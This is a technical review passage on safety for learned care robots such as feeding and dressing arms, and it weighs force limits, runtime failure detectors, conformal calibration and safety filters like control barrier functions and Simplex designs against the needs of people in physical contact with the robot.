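A limited search in December 2026 found no dressing trial from that year with disabled or older participants. The closest study was *Dressing in Motion*, by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), a separate team led from Hong Kong. They trained a policy on 210 demonstrations in which the arm stayed still. A second program tracks the uncovered part of the arm and shifts each planned movement to follow it. Each update takes less than 10 milliseconds on average, so this robot can follow a moving arm much faster than the Carnegie Mellon one. In tests with nine people, the robot covered 88% of the arm on average. The paper gives the participants' heights but not their ages or any impairments.

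The Hong Kong policy does not use force as an input, and its force threshold was 120 N. The studies now span a wide range:

| Study | Force threshold for a stop or pause | People in the test | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | None | 17 | 19–29 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2023 | 15 N | 10 | 19–36 |
| Hao and colleagues, 2025 | 18 N | 12 | 21–39 |
| Rafiq and colleagues, 2025 | 35 N | 2 | Not given |
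| *Dressing in Motion*, 2026 | 120 N | 9 | Not given |

The robots and their sensors differ, so the thresholds are not exactly comparable, but the nearly sevenfold gap between 18 and 120 N is too large for sensor differences to explain. The gap suggests that nobody has established how hard a robot may pull on a sleeve. Rafiq and colleagues expect to refine their bands for older people and people who have had a stroke.

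Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon found that their force model worked for new people of similar age to those in its training data, so they believe it would also work for older people if they trained it on older people. That is plausible, but the model would predict only how much force a movement puts on an older person's arm, not how much force that arm can safely take.

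## Failure detectors for policies trained on demonstrations

A failure detector is a runtime monitor that scores how likely the learned policy is to fail its task. It is meant to react sooner than a force limit, which reacts only once the robot is pressing or pulling too hard. It could in principle stop a feeding robot's arm that has started to move off course before the fork reaches anyone.

A network can be trained to detect failures from many successful and failed runs, but failures are hard to collect because they take so many forms. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a policy that only had to put a square nut on a peg. The policy let the nut slip early or late, set it down tilted in various directions, or never picked it up. FAIL-Detect, the detector Xu and colleagues built at the Toyota Research Institute, therefore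 learns only from successful runs.

### Turning a scene into a score

FAIL-Detect first turns what the robot senses, and in some versions what the policy plans to do, into a single score for how unfamiliar the situation is. It then compares this score with a threshold that changes during the task.

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores. The one that did best overall, logpZO, uses a network *f* that learns to turn observations into random noise. In training, the program pairs each observation *O* from the demonstrations (image features and the state of the robot) with a random vector *Z*, and *f* learns to predict the step from one to the other, *Z* − *O*. While the robot works, the detector applies the learned step to each new observation and measures how far from zero the result lands:

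score = ‖*O* + *f*(*O*)‖².

For a familiar observation, the result should look like ordinary noise. The network never learned the right step for unfamiliar observations, so their results tend to land further out and get higher scores.

Another of the nine, random network distillation, scores the observation and the planned action together. It trains one network on successful data to copy the output of another, whose random weights never change. The copy is accurate only for inputs like those in the training data, so the gap between the two outputs serves as the score. This gap does not measure danger, and neither does logpZO or the PR2 detector's score.

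### Where the threshold comes from

FAIL-Detect sets the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past cases into a limit with a known error rate. The method works for any distribution of scores. The simplest version needs only the highest score from each of *n* successful runs.

Suppose the next successful run is of the same kind as those *n*, so that all *n* + 1 runs could equally well have come in any order. Statisticians call this exchangeability. The new run's highest score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to *n* + 1. If the threshold is the *k*-th lowest of the *n* recorded scores, the new run causes a false alarm only if it ranks above *k*, which has the probability

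(*n* + 1 − *k*) / (*n* + 1).

For this to be no more than a chosen rate *a*, *k* has to be at least (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*). Ranks are whole numbers, so the rule is

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and a 5% rate, 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, and the threshold is the 49th score. With 18 runs, 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, and the rule asks for the 19th of 18 scores, which doesn't exist. Nineteen runs are just enough, and the threshold is then the highest score of all. Fewer than 19 runs give no usable threshold at 5%.

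Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, apply this rule to a small set of successful runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes a detector that takes the plain percentile without the "+ 1", and so treats its false-alarm level as approximate. With 50 runs, the plain 95th percentile could be the 48th score, which allows a false-alarm rate of 3/51, or 5.9%.

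If each bite counts as one run, a 5% rate means an average of 1.5 false alarms in a 30-bite meal. Some users might accept that. Limiting false alarms to an average of one a week, at three such meals a day, would require a rate of 1 in 630. By the same rule, the detector would then need data from at least 629 successful bites before it could be used, all collected under the conditions in which the robot will operate.

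The 5% is also an average over all the sets of calibration runs that the engineers might have collected, and a particular robot has only one such set. With 50 runs, the 49th score is too low if at most one of the 50 happened to fall among the top 5% of all successful runs. The chance of that is

0.95⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 0.28.

So more than a quarter of robots calibrated this way would have a long-run false-alarm rate above 5%, and their users could not detect this from the calibration data.

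### FAIL-Detect on towels and spills

Like the PR2's detector, FAIL-Detect uses a threshold that varies during the task. It builds a band around the usual course of a run:

1. It averages the scores of one group of successful runs at each moment *t*, which gives μₜ.
2. For each run in a second group, it finds the largest amount by which the score ever exceeds that average.
3. It takes the 95th percentile of these excesses as the width *h*.
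4. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds μₜ + *h*·*s*ₜ, where *s*ₜ can widen the band at moments when successful runs vary more.

The 5% applies to the whole run rather than to each moment, because step 2 takes the largest excess over the run.

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on four simulated tasks, such as passing a hammer between two arms, and on two tasks with a real two-armed robot, which folded a towel in one and set a fallen cup upright and wiped up the spill in the other. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Both figures use whichever score did best in each case, so a maker who had to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

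The alarms made sense to a human observer. They came when the nut slipped from the gripper, the arms dropped the hammer or the second fold went wrong. On average, they came before a successful run would have finished. This is early enough to save time on an attempt that will fail, but it helps less when the slip is itself the accident.

For the real-robot thresholds, the width *h* was based on only 12 to 23 runs, and on fewer than 19 in five of the eight configurations. With 12 runs, the lowest false-alarm rate that *h* can support, even when set to the largest excess, is 1 in 13, or 7.7%. Xu and colleagues noted that changing the nominal rate between 1% and 10% made little difference on the real tasks because there were so few runs to choose a percentile from.

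Xu and colleagues also changed the scene. The towel started crumpled with a blue spatula beside it, or the robot had to wipe with a green towel after learning with white and grey ones. With thresholds set from the familiar scenes, many of the scores flagged most runs, including successful ones. Setting thresholds from successful runs in the changed scene was meant to correct this, but it would require someone to watch the robot succeed a dozen or more times in every new home. Xu and colleagues point out that successful runs in the changed scenes were often slow and jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. That is a fair point for a robot working near a face, but it also means that the published false-alarm rates depend on what the researchers counted as a success.

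### What the 5% does not cover

The guarantee is that successful runs like the calibration runs will seldom cause an alarm. It does not ensure that the detector will catch failures, and a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The same limit applies to *SAFE* (2025), a detector for vision-language-action models that sets its threshold in a similar way.

A new home breaks the assumption behind the guarantee, as the green towel did, and slower changes can break it too. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changed surroundings, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons why such guarantees do not strictly hold once a robot is in use. For a care robot, day-to-day changes in the user are another reason.

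The robot can even cause the change. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes how this happens when a vehicle or robot moves near a pedestrian. A new safety margin changes how the robot moves, the pedestrian reacts differently, and the data used to set the margin no longer match the pedestrian's behaviour. At the table, a robot that starts to pause before each bite may teach its user to lean forward to meet the fork, a posture that no calibration run contained. Jae-Seong Lee's complaint about the ISO revision, that robot and person keep changing each other's behaviour, also applies to the statistics.

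The detector can also miss harmful behavior that was present in the calibration runs. If the robot pressed the spoon too hard against the lip in some of those runs but still delivered the food, the researchers would have counted them as successes. The method then sets the threshold high enough to let most of them pass.

### Sentinel: changing plans and lack of progress

A policy can also fail in a scene that resembles those in its demonstrations. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) divide failures into those in which the policy behaves erratically and those in which it behaves consistently but does the wrong thing. Their system, Sentinel, has a separate detector for each.

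Sentinel detects erratic behaviour by comparing consecutive action chunks. If a policy plans 16 movements, carries out eight and then plans 16 more, the two plans overlap for eight movements. A policy that is working properly should plan roughly the same movements for the overlap both times. But there may be two good ways round an obstacle, and the policy may pick either, so two single samples can differ even when nothing is wrong. Sentinel therefore samples many chunks at each step, measures how far apart the two sets are, and adds up these distances over the run. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

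Sentinel uses a vision-language model to detect failures in which the robot moves steadily but does the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place. The model receives the video so far, a task description, the time elapsed and the time limit, and assesses whether the robot is making progress. An alarm from either detector stops the robot.

The two detectors complement each other. On simulated tasks where most failures were calm, the consistency check alone caught 44% of them and the combination caught 93%. On a simulated task where two mobile arms closed a box and failures were mostly erratic, the combination caught all of them but wrongly flagged 13% of the successes. In the one real task, pushing a chair to a target position, the combination caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. The alarms came on average 9.6 seconds after the start.

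A detector that misses one failure in four would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056), so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The threshold for the chair was also set using only ten successful runs, too few to support a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11.

Speed is a bigger obstacle for care. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond, and an arm moving at 0.1 metres per second covers 1.4 metres in that time. Agia and colleagues sensibly reserve the model for failures that are not urgent and leave the urgent ones to the consistency check, which they say needs negligible computation. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step for the same check with 256 samples, against 0.04 seconds or less for logpZO, so they left it out of their tests on the real robot. Computing time depends on the computer and the number of samples, so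 both groups may be right about their own set-ups. At 1.45 seconds, though, the fork would travel nearly 15 cm before the result arrived.

### FIPER: two warning signs at once

Sentinel detects failures as they occur. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) introduces FIPER, a detector meant to raise the alarm earlier, while the policy is still heading for failure. FIPER raises an alarm only if the observations have been unfamiliar for several steps and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain. It requires both conditions because a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and even successful demonstrations contain moments of hesitation.

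FIPER scores unfamiliarity by applying random network distillation to the policy's own encoding of what it senses. To score uncertainty, it samples a batch of action chunks and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread across different actions. Variance would be misleading here, because it is large when half the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, even though the policy has two clear plans. If the sampled positions are sorted into ten bins, samples split equally between two bins give an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, however far apart the bins are, while samples spread evenly over all ten give ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

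Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and the chair-pushing task from Sentinel). It caught 91% of failures, on average after 30% of the maximum run length, but it also flagged 35% of the successful runs. If each bite counted as one run, that rate would mean ten or eleven interruptions in a 30-bite meal in which nothing went wrong.

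FIPER also has a conformal guarantee, but it does not cover the threshold that produced these figures. That threshold is a percentile calculated separately for each moment, so a run has many chances to cross it. With a band that the guarantee covers, FIPER caught 72% of failures, flagged 16% of successes and gave its alarm at 47% of the maximum run length. That false alarm rate is still above the 1% to 10% the researchers had calibrated for, probably because the test included successes in altered scenes.

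| Detector and test | Failures caught | Successes wrongly flagged | When the alarm came |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, towel and spill | Balanced accuracy about 74% | Included in the balanced accuracy | On average before a success would have ended |
| Sentinel, real chair | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s after the start |
| FIPER, main threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% of maximum run length |
| FIPER, band with guarantee | 72% | 16% | 47% of maximum run length |
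| Huang and colleagues, surgical tasks | 95.6% | 2.5% | 0.98 s after the failure began |

The surgical detector has the best figures, but it was tested in a setting very different from a home. Huang and colleagues monitored four tasks, including picking up a needle and pulling back tissue, with a separate threshold for each. Each set-up had one fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist, and the figures in the table come from the wrist camera. The researchers caused 230 of the 320 failures themselves, for example by freezing the camera picture or opening the gripper. They are the only ones in the table to measure the delay from the onset of the failure, which matters more to a user than the fraction of the run. A robot moving at 0.1 metres per second travels almost 10 cm during the 0.98-second delay.

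Römer and colleagues suggest letting either warning sign trigger the alarm, with a more conservative threshold, when a failure could directly endanger people. This caught 93% of failures, only slightly more than the main version, and flagged 57% of successes. A user would lose more than half of all successful bites to false alarms and would probably have someone switch the detector off.

Newer work has not removed the trade-off. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) follows FIPER's procedure with a version of the vision-language-action model π0.5 on nine simulated tasks. Its best detector was 79% accurate and raised its alarms at 47% of the maximum length.

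### How much of this a timer could do

Most of these tests end a successful run when the robot succeeds but let a failed one continue until the time limit. Failed runs therefore last longer, and a detector can score well just by flagging long runs. In one pair of Sentinel's chair runs, the successful run ended at step 16 and the failed run at step 48. A timer that raises an alarm when a run lasts longer than usual would have gone off at step 24 and received full credit for detecting the failure.

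Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, built such a clock, which uses no sensor at all, and put it through the same calibration as the real detectors. For an alarm at step τ, its balanced accuracy is

½ × (share of failures longer than τ + share of successes no longer than τ).

On the T-pushing task, every failed run lasted until the time limit, and 94% of successful runs ended before the clock's alarm. This gave the clock a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 71% for FIPER. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. On Sentinel's chair data, it reached 90%, and none of the consistency checks or vision-language models was reliably better.

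On a measure that gives more credit for early alarms, the clock never scored significantly higher than FIPER. FIPER did less well on the test closest to a care robot's needs. Li and colleagues took only the runs still in progress after a quarter of the maximum length and checked whether FIPER had distinguished future failures from future successes by then. Its balanced accuracy, which would be 50% for guessing, was 67% for the rope, 60% for stacking, 55% for sorting and 53% for the T.

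To check that the stopping rule was responsible, they ran a learned policy in 816 new simulated episodes and changed only the rule for ending a run. The clock's result rose from 50% to 96.5%. Römer and colleagues had suspected something similar in 2025, when they found that scores that add up over a run, as Sentinel's do, detect failures mainly by the length of the run.

A timer can be useful. The dressing robot at Carnegie Mellon ended a trial after 80 steps, which limited how long it could pull on a sleeve. A timer needs no neural network, but it cannot distinguish a spoon heading for the mouth from one heading for the eye, and it stops the robot only when the time limit is reached. A company that wants to sell a learned detector as a protection for users should at least show that it works better than a timer.

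### Telling harmless oddities from failures

Many false alarms come from harmless events, such as a visitor walking past behind the table. FIDeL, the detector presented in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026), handles these in a separate step. It first divides the camera image into patches and compares them with a stored summary of the demonstrations. It uses the best match from any moment of the task, so a run that is merely slower than usual does not count as anomalous. If too many patches exceed their conformal thresholds, FIDeL gives a vision-language model the image, a matching image from a demonstration and a map of the suspicious areas, and the model classifies the anomaly as harmless or a failure.

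Rolland and colleagues also recorded a dataset, BotFails, with ten tasks, six of them domestic, such as pouring coffee and clearing away dishes. The domestic tasks are closer to care than tasks with a T-shaped block, but a person steered the robot in these recordings, and only a separate soldering task used a learned policy. In the test of the whole system, FIDeL flagged 85.8% of the images that showed a failure and raised no alarm on 74.8% of the others. These figures can't be compared with FIPER's because they are shares of images, not of runs. The language model filtered out many false alarms, but also a few genuine failures.

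FIDeL sets its thresholds from a person's demonstrations, not from successful runs of the policy. A policy seldom moves exactly as the demonstrator did, so the calibration data differ from the data in use even before the robot leaves the laboratory. The calibration data are also few. With 40 demonstrations, half would go into the stored summary, and if the rest were split evenly again, ten would set the width of the band.

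FIDeL uses a model to judge whether an anomaly threatens the task. This is a problem for a care robot, because a person can show distress without disrupting the task. A grimace does not stop the robot from delivering a spoonful, and neither does a hand raised in protest unless it blocks the spoon, so a filter working as designed might dismiss both. The designer could rewrite the task description so that signs of distress count as failures, but someone would then have to test whether the model recognises them in people whose faces move little or involuntarily.

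### Warnings with a chosen lead time

The guarantees described so far limit false alarms. In *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) instead prove a limit on how often failures occur without a timely warning. The user chooses both the limit and how far ahead the warning must come. This is much closer to what a person being fed by a robot would want. If the fork moves at 0.1 metres per second, a two-second warning leaves 20 cm in which to stop.

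A system that warned at the start of every run would meet this guarantee, so Katz and colleagues also train theirs to raise few false alarms. In small problems where they could calculate the lowest possible false-alarm rate, the system came close to it. They also tried the method on larger simulations of a walking humanoid and of a quadcopter avoiding obstacles.

This guarantee also needs exchangeability. Unusually, Katz and colleagues tested what happens without it, and found that the rate of failures without a warning rose fairly gradually instead of jumping. The result is encouraging, but a simulated disturbance to a quadcopter is weak evidence about a new user with a different posture. The calibration would also be hard to carry over to a feeding robot. Agia and colleagues note that a guarantee of catching failures requires failed runs as well as successful ones, and the failed runs would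 have to be produced on a dummy or in simulation.

### No test with a person in contact

When a humanoid falls or a quadcopter hits a wall, the task failure is also the dangerous event. In the other experiments, task failure and danger are largely unrelated. The towel task, for example, counted as a success if the towel ended up folded in the corner of the table, regardless of what the robot had hit on the way.

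None of these studies tested a detector while the robot was touching a person. The closest was a FAIL-Detect experiment in which someone pulled the towel out of place between two folds. The PR2's anomaly detector monitored people as they ate, but the robot's arm followed planned paths rather than a learned policy. Li and colleagues state that their audit does not show a benefit for physical safety.

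These detectors would have difficulty with contact because they depend mostly on cameras and on the robot's own position and plans. Once a fork is between the lips, the camera cannot show what the tines are touching. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts such as whether the gripper was open, and they suggest adding sound and touch. The person being fed also moves, chews and talks, which can make a scene unfamiliar without making it dangerous.

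Researchers could begin with a dummy head that has force sensors in the lips and palate. They would label every run for whether the food arrived and, separately, for whether the force stayed within a limit. They would look most closely at runs in which the robot delivered the food but pressed too hard. Under current measures, an alarm during such a run counts as a false alarm, so a detector gets a better score for staying silent.

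## Safety filters that override the policy

A failure detector only raises an alarm. To protect anyone, the robot must then move differently, and a safety filter supplies the new command.

### The Simplex architecture

Many filters follow a design called the Simplex architecture, which pairs an untrusted controller with a trusted one. The untrusted controller, such as a neural network, runs the machine while a monitor checks a safety condition. When that condition is about to fail, a switch gives control to the trusted controller, which is simple enough for engineers to verify. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

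*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the fallback controller only has to keep the machine safe or bring it back to safety, not do the machine's job. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a single predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull.

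The hard part is timing the switch, because the fallback has to take over while it can still prevent the harm. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, present a method for robot arms called SARA shield. It repeats these steps in every control cycle:

1. It plans one short step of the movement the policy wants, followed by a complete braking movement.
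2. It calculates all the places that the arm and the person's body could reach during that plan.
3. If the whole plan is safe, the arm carries out the one short step.
4. If not, the arm carries out the braking movement from the last plan that passed.

The arm starts at rest and takes each step only after the safety filter has checked a way for the arm to stop, so it can always stop, whatever the policy commands. This keeps the person safe provided that braking is safe, which is doubtful when the arm is holding a fork in someone's mouth.

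In the traditional design, the fallback controller keeps control permanently once it takes over, so its first intervention on a feeding robot would end the meal. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the neural network and to retrain it after an unsafe command. The paper's case studies include a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

### Keeping a distance with a control barrier function

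A Simplex switch is all or nothing, whereas a control barrier function tightens the limit gradually as the robot gets closer to danger. The standard theory, summarised in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), starts from a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary.

Suppose a fork must stay at least a distance *d*₀ from the face, and its current distance is *d*. Then *h* = *d* − *d*₀ is the remaining margin. The barrier condition limits how fast the margin may shrink:

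d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*k*·*h*.

If the head is still, the margin shrinks at the fork's approach speed *v*, so the condition becomes

*v* ≤ *k*(*d* − *d*₀).

With *k* = 2 per second, the fork may approach at up to 0.2 metres per second when 10 cm of margin remain, and at up to 0.02 metres per second when 1 cm remains. If the policy commands 0.15 metres per second with 4 cm left, the filter cuts the speed to 0.08 metres per second. In three dimensions, the filter selects the permitted velocity closest to the one the policy commanded, so it does not change sideways or backward movement. If the fork starts with a margin of 10 cm and always moves at the speed limit, the margin after *t* seconds is 10 cm × e^(−2*t*), which is 1.4 cm after one second and 0.2 cm after two, and never reaches zero.

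This guarantee holds only if the robot can always obey the limit. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that many papers claim the guarantee for a plausible *h*, which Kim calls a candidate, without showing that the motors can satisfy the condition. To follow the limit exactly, the fork has to decelerate at *k*²(*d* − *d*₀). With 10 cm of margin, that is 0.4 m/s² for *k* = 2 but 2.5 m/s² for *k* = 5, which a weak or heavy arm may not achieve.

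Kim simulated easy and hard cases, with 100 trials for each setting. A three-joint arm that carried out velocity commands immediately never hit an obstacle, even with a crude rule that only checked the next position. A simulated robot with inertia, which could only accelerate and brake, collided in 87% to 93% of trials under the crude rule. With a barrier function and low values of *k*, it never collided, but with the highest values it collided in 50% to 82% of trials. A light feeding arm moving at 0.1 metres per second is close to the easy case, so a filter's success on that arm would be little evidence that it would work on a robot that lifts people.

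A moving head makes even the easy case hard. If the user leans towards the fork at 0.1 metres per second, that speed uses up part of the allowance:

*v* ≤ *k*(*d* − *d*₀) − 0.1 m/s.

With 5 cm of margin, the fork has to stand still, and with 1 cm it has to retreat at 0.08 metres per second. The Washington feeding arm moved at no more than 0.12 metres per second near the face, so it could not keep its distance from a head that jerked forward faster than that. Kim also simulated a robot among 20 moving obstacles. Adding a barrier filter to its learned policy reduced collisions from 19.4% of runs to 10.8%. One reason some collisions remained is that several limits can apply at once, and the robot may have no movement that satisfies them all.

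### When contact is the task

A feeding robot cannot feed anyone under a rule that keeps the fork at least *d*₀ from the face. If *d*₀ is 2 cm, the fork stops short of the mouth, and even if *d*₀ is zero, it slows almost to a stop at the lips and never enters. A dressing robot has the same problem from the moment the sleeve touches the hand. The filter therefore has to permit contact and limit how it happens.

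The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) lists force and energy among the main quantities to limit. A filter can limit energy by capping the robot's speed. *ContactRL* (2025) describes a filter that slows a learned policy's movements to keep the arm's kinetic energy low enough for a 50-newton limit on contact force. SARA shield also permits contact if the energy is below an injury threshold for the body part concerned. It uses a lower threshold if the robot could trap the person against something, since people can safely withstand up to 20 times more force when free to recoil.

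An energy limit protects against a blow but not against steady pressure. Slowing an arm from 100 millimetres per second to 1 cuts its kinetic energy by a factor of 10,000, yet its motors can still push a fork hard into the palate. Thumm and colleagues designed SARA shield to limit the initial impact and leave sustained pressure to a separate mechanism. They also assume that the person does not move into a harmful contact, but people being fed lean towards the fork on purpose, and a spasm could push them onto it.

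Sustained pressure needs a limit on force. *Barrier functions enable safety-conscious force-feedback control* (2022) replaces the minimum distance with a maximum force, which the designer sets directly. A simplified version shows how this works. If the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness *K*, force rises at a rate of *K*·*v*, and the barrier condition becomes

*v* ≤ *k*(*F*_max − *F*) / *K*.

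With *k* = 2 per second, a force limit of 4 N and a soft lip with a stiffness of 1 N per millimetre, the fork may press forward at up to 8 millimetres per second when it first touches the lip, and at up to 2 millimetres per second once the force reaches 3 N. If the fork hits a tooth 100 times stiffer at 8 millimetres per second, the force reaches 4 N within 5 milliseconds. A filter tuned for lips would need very fast force readings to protect teeth, so the fork must also approach slowly.

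The barrier condition restricts only movement that raises the force, so the fork can always back away. The Washington arm's force limit did not allow this when the fork was stuck against the plate. *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) describes a robot that changes how much it yields during a bite. With a strawberry, the fork might yield easily on the way in, then hold firm so that the user can pull the fruit off. A filter with such rules has to detect which phase the bite is in, and it applies the wrong limit if it gets the phase wrong.

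Limits like these act only once contact begins. The learned dressing filter of Sun and colleagues instead predicted the force in advance, but it depended on the person keeping their arm still.

### TAIL-Safe: steering a cloned policy back

TAIL-Safe is a learned filter for policies trained on demonstrations. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, aim to keep the robot in situations where its policy usually succeeds. Their filter gives each moment three scores:

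- **Visibility:** how well the camera can see the target object.
- **Recognisability:** how closely the image resembles those in the demonstrations.
- **Graspability:** how well the gripper lines up with a good grasp.

A small network combines them into one number, *h*, which is positive when success is still likely. Their weights have to change during the task because the gripper hides the object as it closes. With equal weights, the filter classified none of 152 safe runs as safe.

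A good score now does not rule out trouble later, so a second network estimates the lowest score still to come. For a situation *s* and action *a*, its training is based on

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = min( *h*(*s*, *a*), 0.99 × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) ),

where *s*′ is the next situation and *a*′ is what the policy would do there. One bad moment ahead lowers *Q*, however good the other moments are.

The network needs many examples of failure to learn what leads to it. Ahmed and Begum produced these in a digital twin, a three-dimensional copy of the scene that a computer built from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They moved and turned the objects, added noise to the policy's actions, and recorded about 500 runs per task, of which roughly 40% failed.

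On the real robot, the filter leaves an action unchanged if *Q* is zero or more. If *Q* is negative, the filter changes the action in small steps, each in the direction that raises *Q* fastest, until *Q* is no longer negative or it has taken ten steps. This works only if *Q* slopes clearly towards better actions, so Ahmed and Begum trained it to peak at the actions from successful runs and fall off smoothly around them. With this shaping and a limit on how abruptly *Q* can change, the method recovered from all the unsafe starting points, compared with 20% without them. A learned barrier function without the shaping identified unsafe states almost as well, but its corrections worked only 6.9% of the time.

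The tests used a robot arm that picked a particular sweet out of clutter or put an object in a bowl. Objects were up to 5 cm and 30 degrees away from their positions in the demonstrations. On the real arm, the unaided policy succeeded 25% of the time with the sweet and 20% with the bowl. With TAIL-Safe, it succeeded in all 50 runs of each task. The 25% can't be an exact share of 50 runs, but the improvement is too large for this to matter. However, a robot that failed 6% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 50 times in a row, and it would fail about twice in a 30-bite meal.

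The paper says the warning comes 410 milliseconds before failure in one place and 23 milliseconds in another. At 0.1 metres per second, a fork travels 4 cm in the longer time and 2 mm in the shorter. The guarantee is also described inconsistently. In the conference abstract, Ahmed and Begum describe a set of situations from which the policy is "guaranteed to succeed". In the full paper, they use the weaker, correct wording "empirically succeeds" and explain that the assurance depends on the accuracy of *Q* and on conditions being like those in training.

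"Safe" in TAIL-Safe means the task is likely to succeed. None of the three scores measures what happens to a person, so the filter could approve a spoon that is in plain view and well aligned but pressing on the palate. The designers could add force to the score, but the twin copies the scene's appearance and not the physics of contact. Even for grasping, the twin predicted success in 8% of the cases that failed in reality. In a demonstration, when a person steered the arm into an unsafe state, TAIL-Safe locked the person's control device and took over. This feature would need care in a feeding robot. Jonathan Ko drove the Washington fork himself because he did not trust its face detector, and a lock like this could have returned control to the software he was avoiding.

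### LeanSafeHRC: a monitor with a proof

*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) takes the opposite approach, with a monitor simple enough for a computer to check proofs about it. Rashid wrote the monitor in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. The proofs are about the same program that runs, so no one has to translate a verified design into code and risk introducing errors.

The monitor receives the distance between the person and the robot, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether a person is present, and whether there is an emergency signal. It compares these inputs with fixed thresholds and assigns one of four risk levels, each of which triggers one action.

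| Risk level | What leads to it | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nobody present, or a person at a safe distance with normal speed and force | Continue |
| Warning | A person within the warning distance, or too high a speed | Reduce speed |
| Danger | A person within the stop distance, or too high a force | Protective stop |
| Emergency | An emergency signal | Emergency stop |

A separate policy lists the actions permitted at each level. Stronger actions than necessary are allowed, so a protective stop is permitted even when the risk is "safe". Rashid proved three main theorems:

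- **Policy soundness:** the monitor always chooses an action that the policy permits for the assessed risk.
- **Safe continuation:** the robot continues normally only if the assessed risk is "safe".
- **Minimal intervention:** the monitor always chooses the mildest permitted action.

Another proof shows that an extra violation can never lower the risk level. The theorems hold for every possible combination of readings and thresholds, which testing could never cover. Rashid also ran the monitor on seven made-up scenarios from an assembly task, such as a person coming too close or too much force, and it gave the expected response each time. The monitor has not yet run on a physical robot or received live sensor data.

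The theorems concern "assessed" risk, which the monitor works out from the readings it receives, and the proofs assume those readings are accurate. If a broken force sensor keeps reporting zero while a fork presses on someone's gum, the monitor can assess the risk as "safe" and let the robot continue, and all three theorems still hold. Rashid leaves the choice of thresholds to whoever builds the robot, and the theorems hold even if the force limit is set to 10,000 N. The proofs also do not cover how often the monitor receives new readings or whether the arm stops when told to.

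A proof of this kind would have prevented few of the problems in the Washington meals. It would not have prevented the emergency stop failure, which a worn adapter caused, or the lost connections to the force sensor. LeanSafeHRC might even have kept the fork stuck against the plate, because it responds to high force with a protective stop, and the force stays high while the fork is stuck. Its "minimal intervention" is limited to four actions, and backing away is not one of them. The distance rule would also trigger a stop before every bite. A feeding version would need different rules and new proofs, although the method could stay the same.

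### The case for a learned filter

Engineers can test a simple filter's assumptions one at a time. They can hang a known weight on the force sensor, time how long the arm takes to stop, and repeat both checks every month. These checks don't depend on the user's appearance or on what the policy has learned. But the filter can react only to what its few sensors measure, so a robot could tip hot soup into someone's lap without exceeding any limit on distance, speed or force.

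Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a learned filter for this kind of accident. It uses a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. An encoder first compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state *z*, and the model makes its predictions in that form. A classifier ℓ(*z*), trained on labelled images, gives a negative number if a failure is visible, such as sweets on the table. The filter then learns a value

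*V*(*z*) = min( ℓ(*z*), the highest *V*(*z*′) that any action can reach ),

where *z*′ is the predicted next state. A negative value means that a spill is coming whatever the robot does. The filter takes over shortly before that point and moves the robot in the way that best avoids a spill. In a simulation with blocks that could topple, *V* turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

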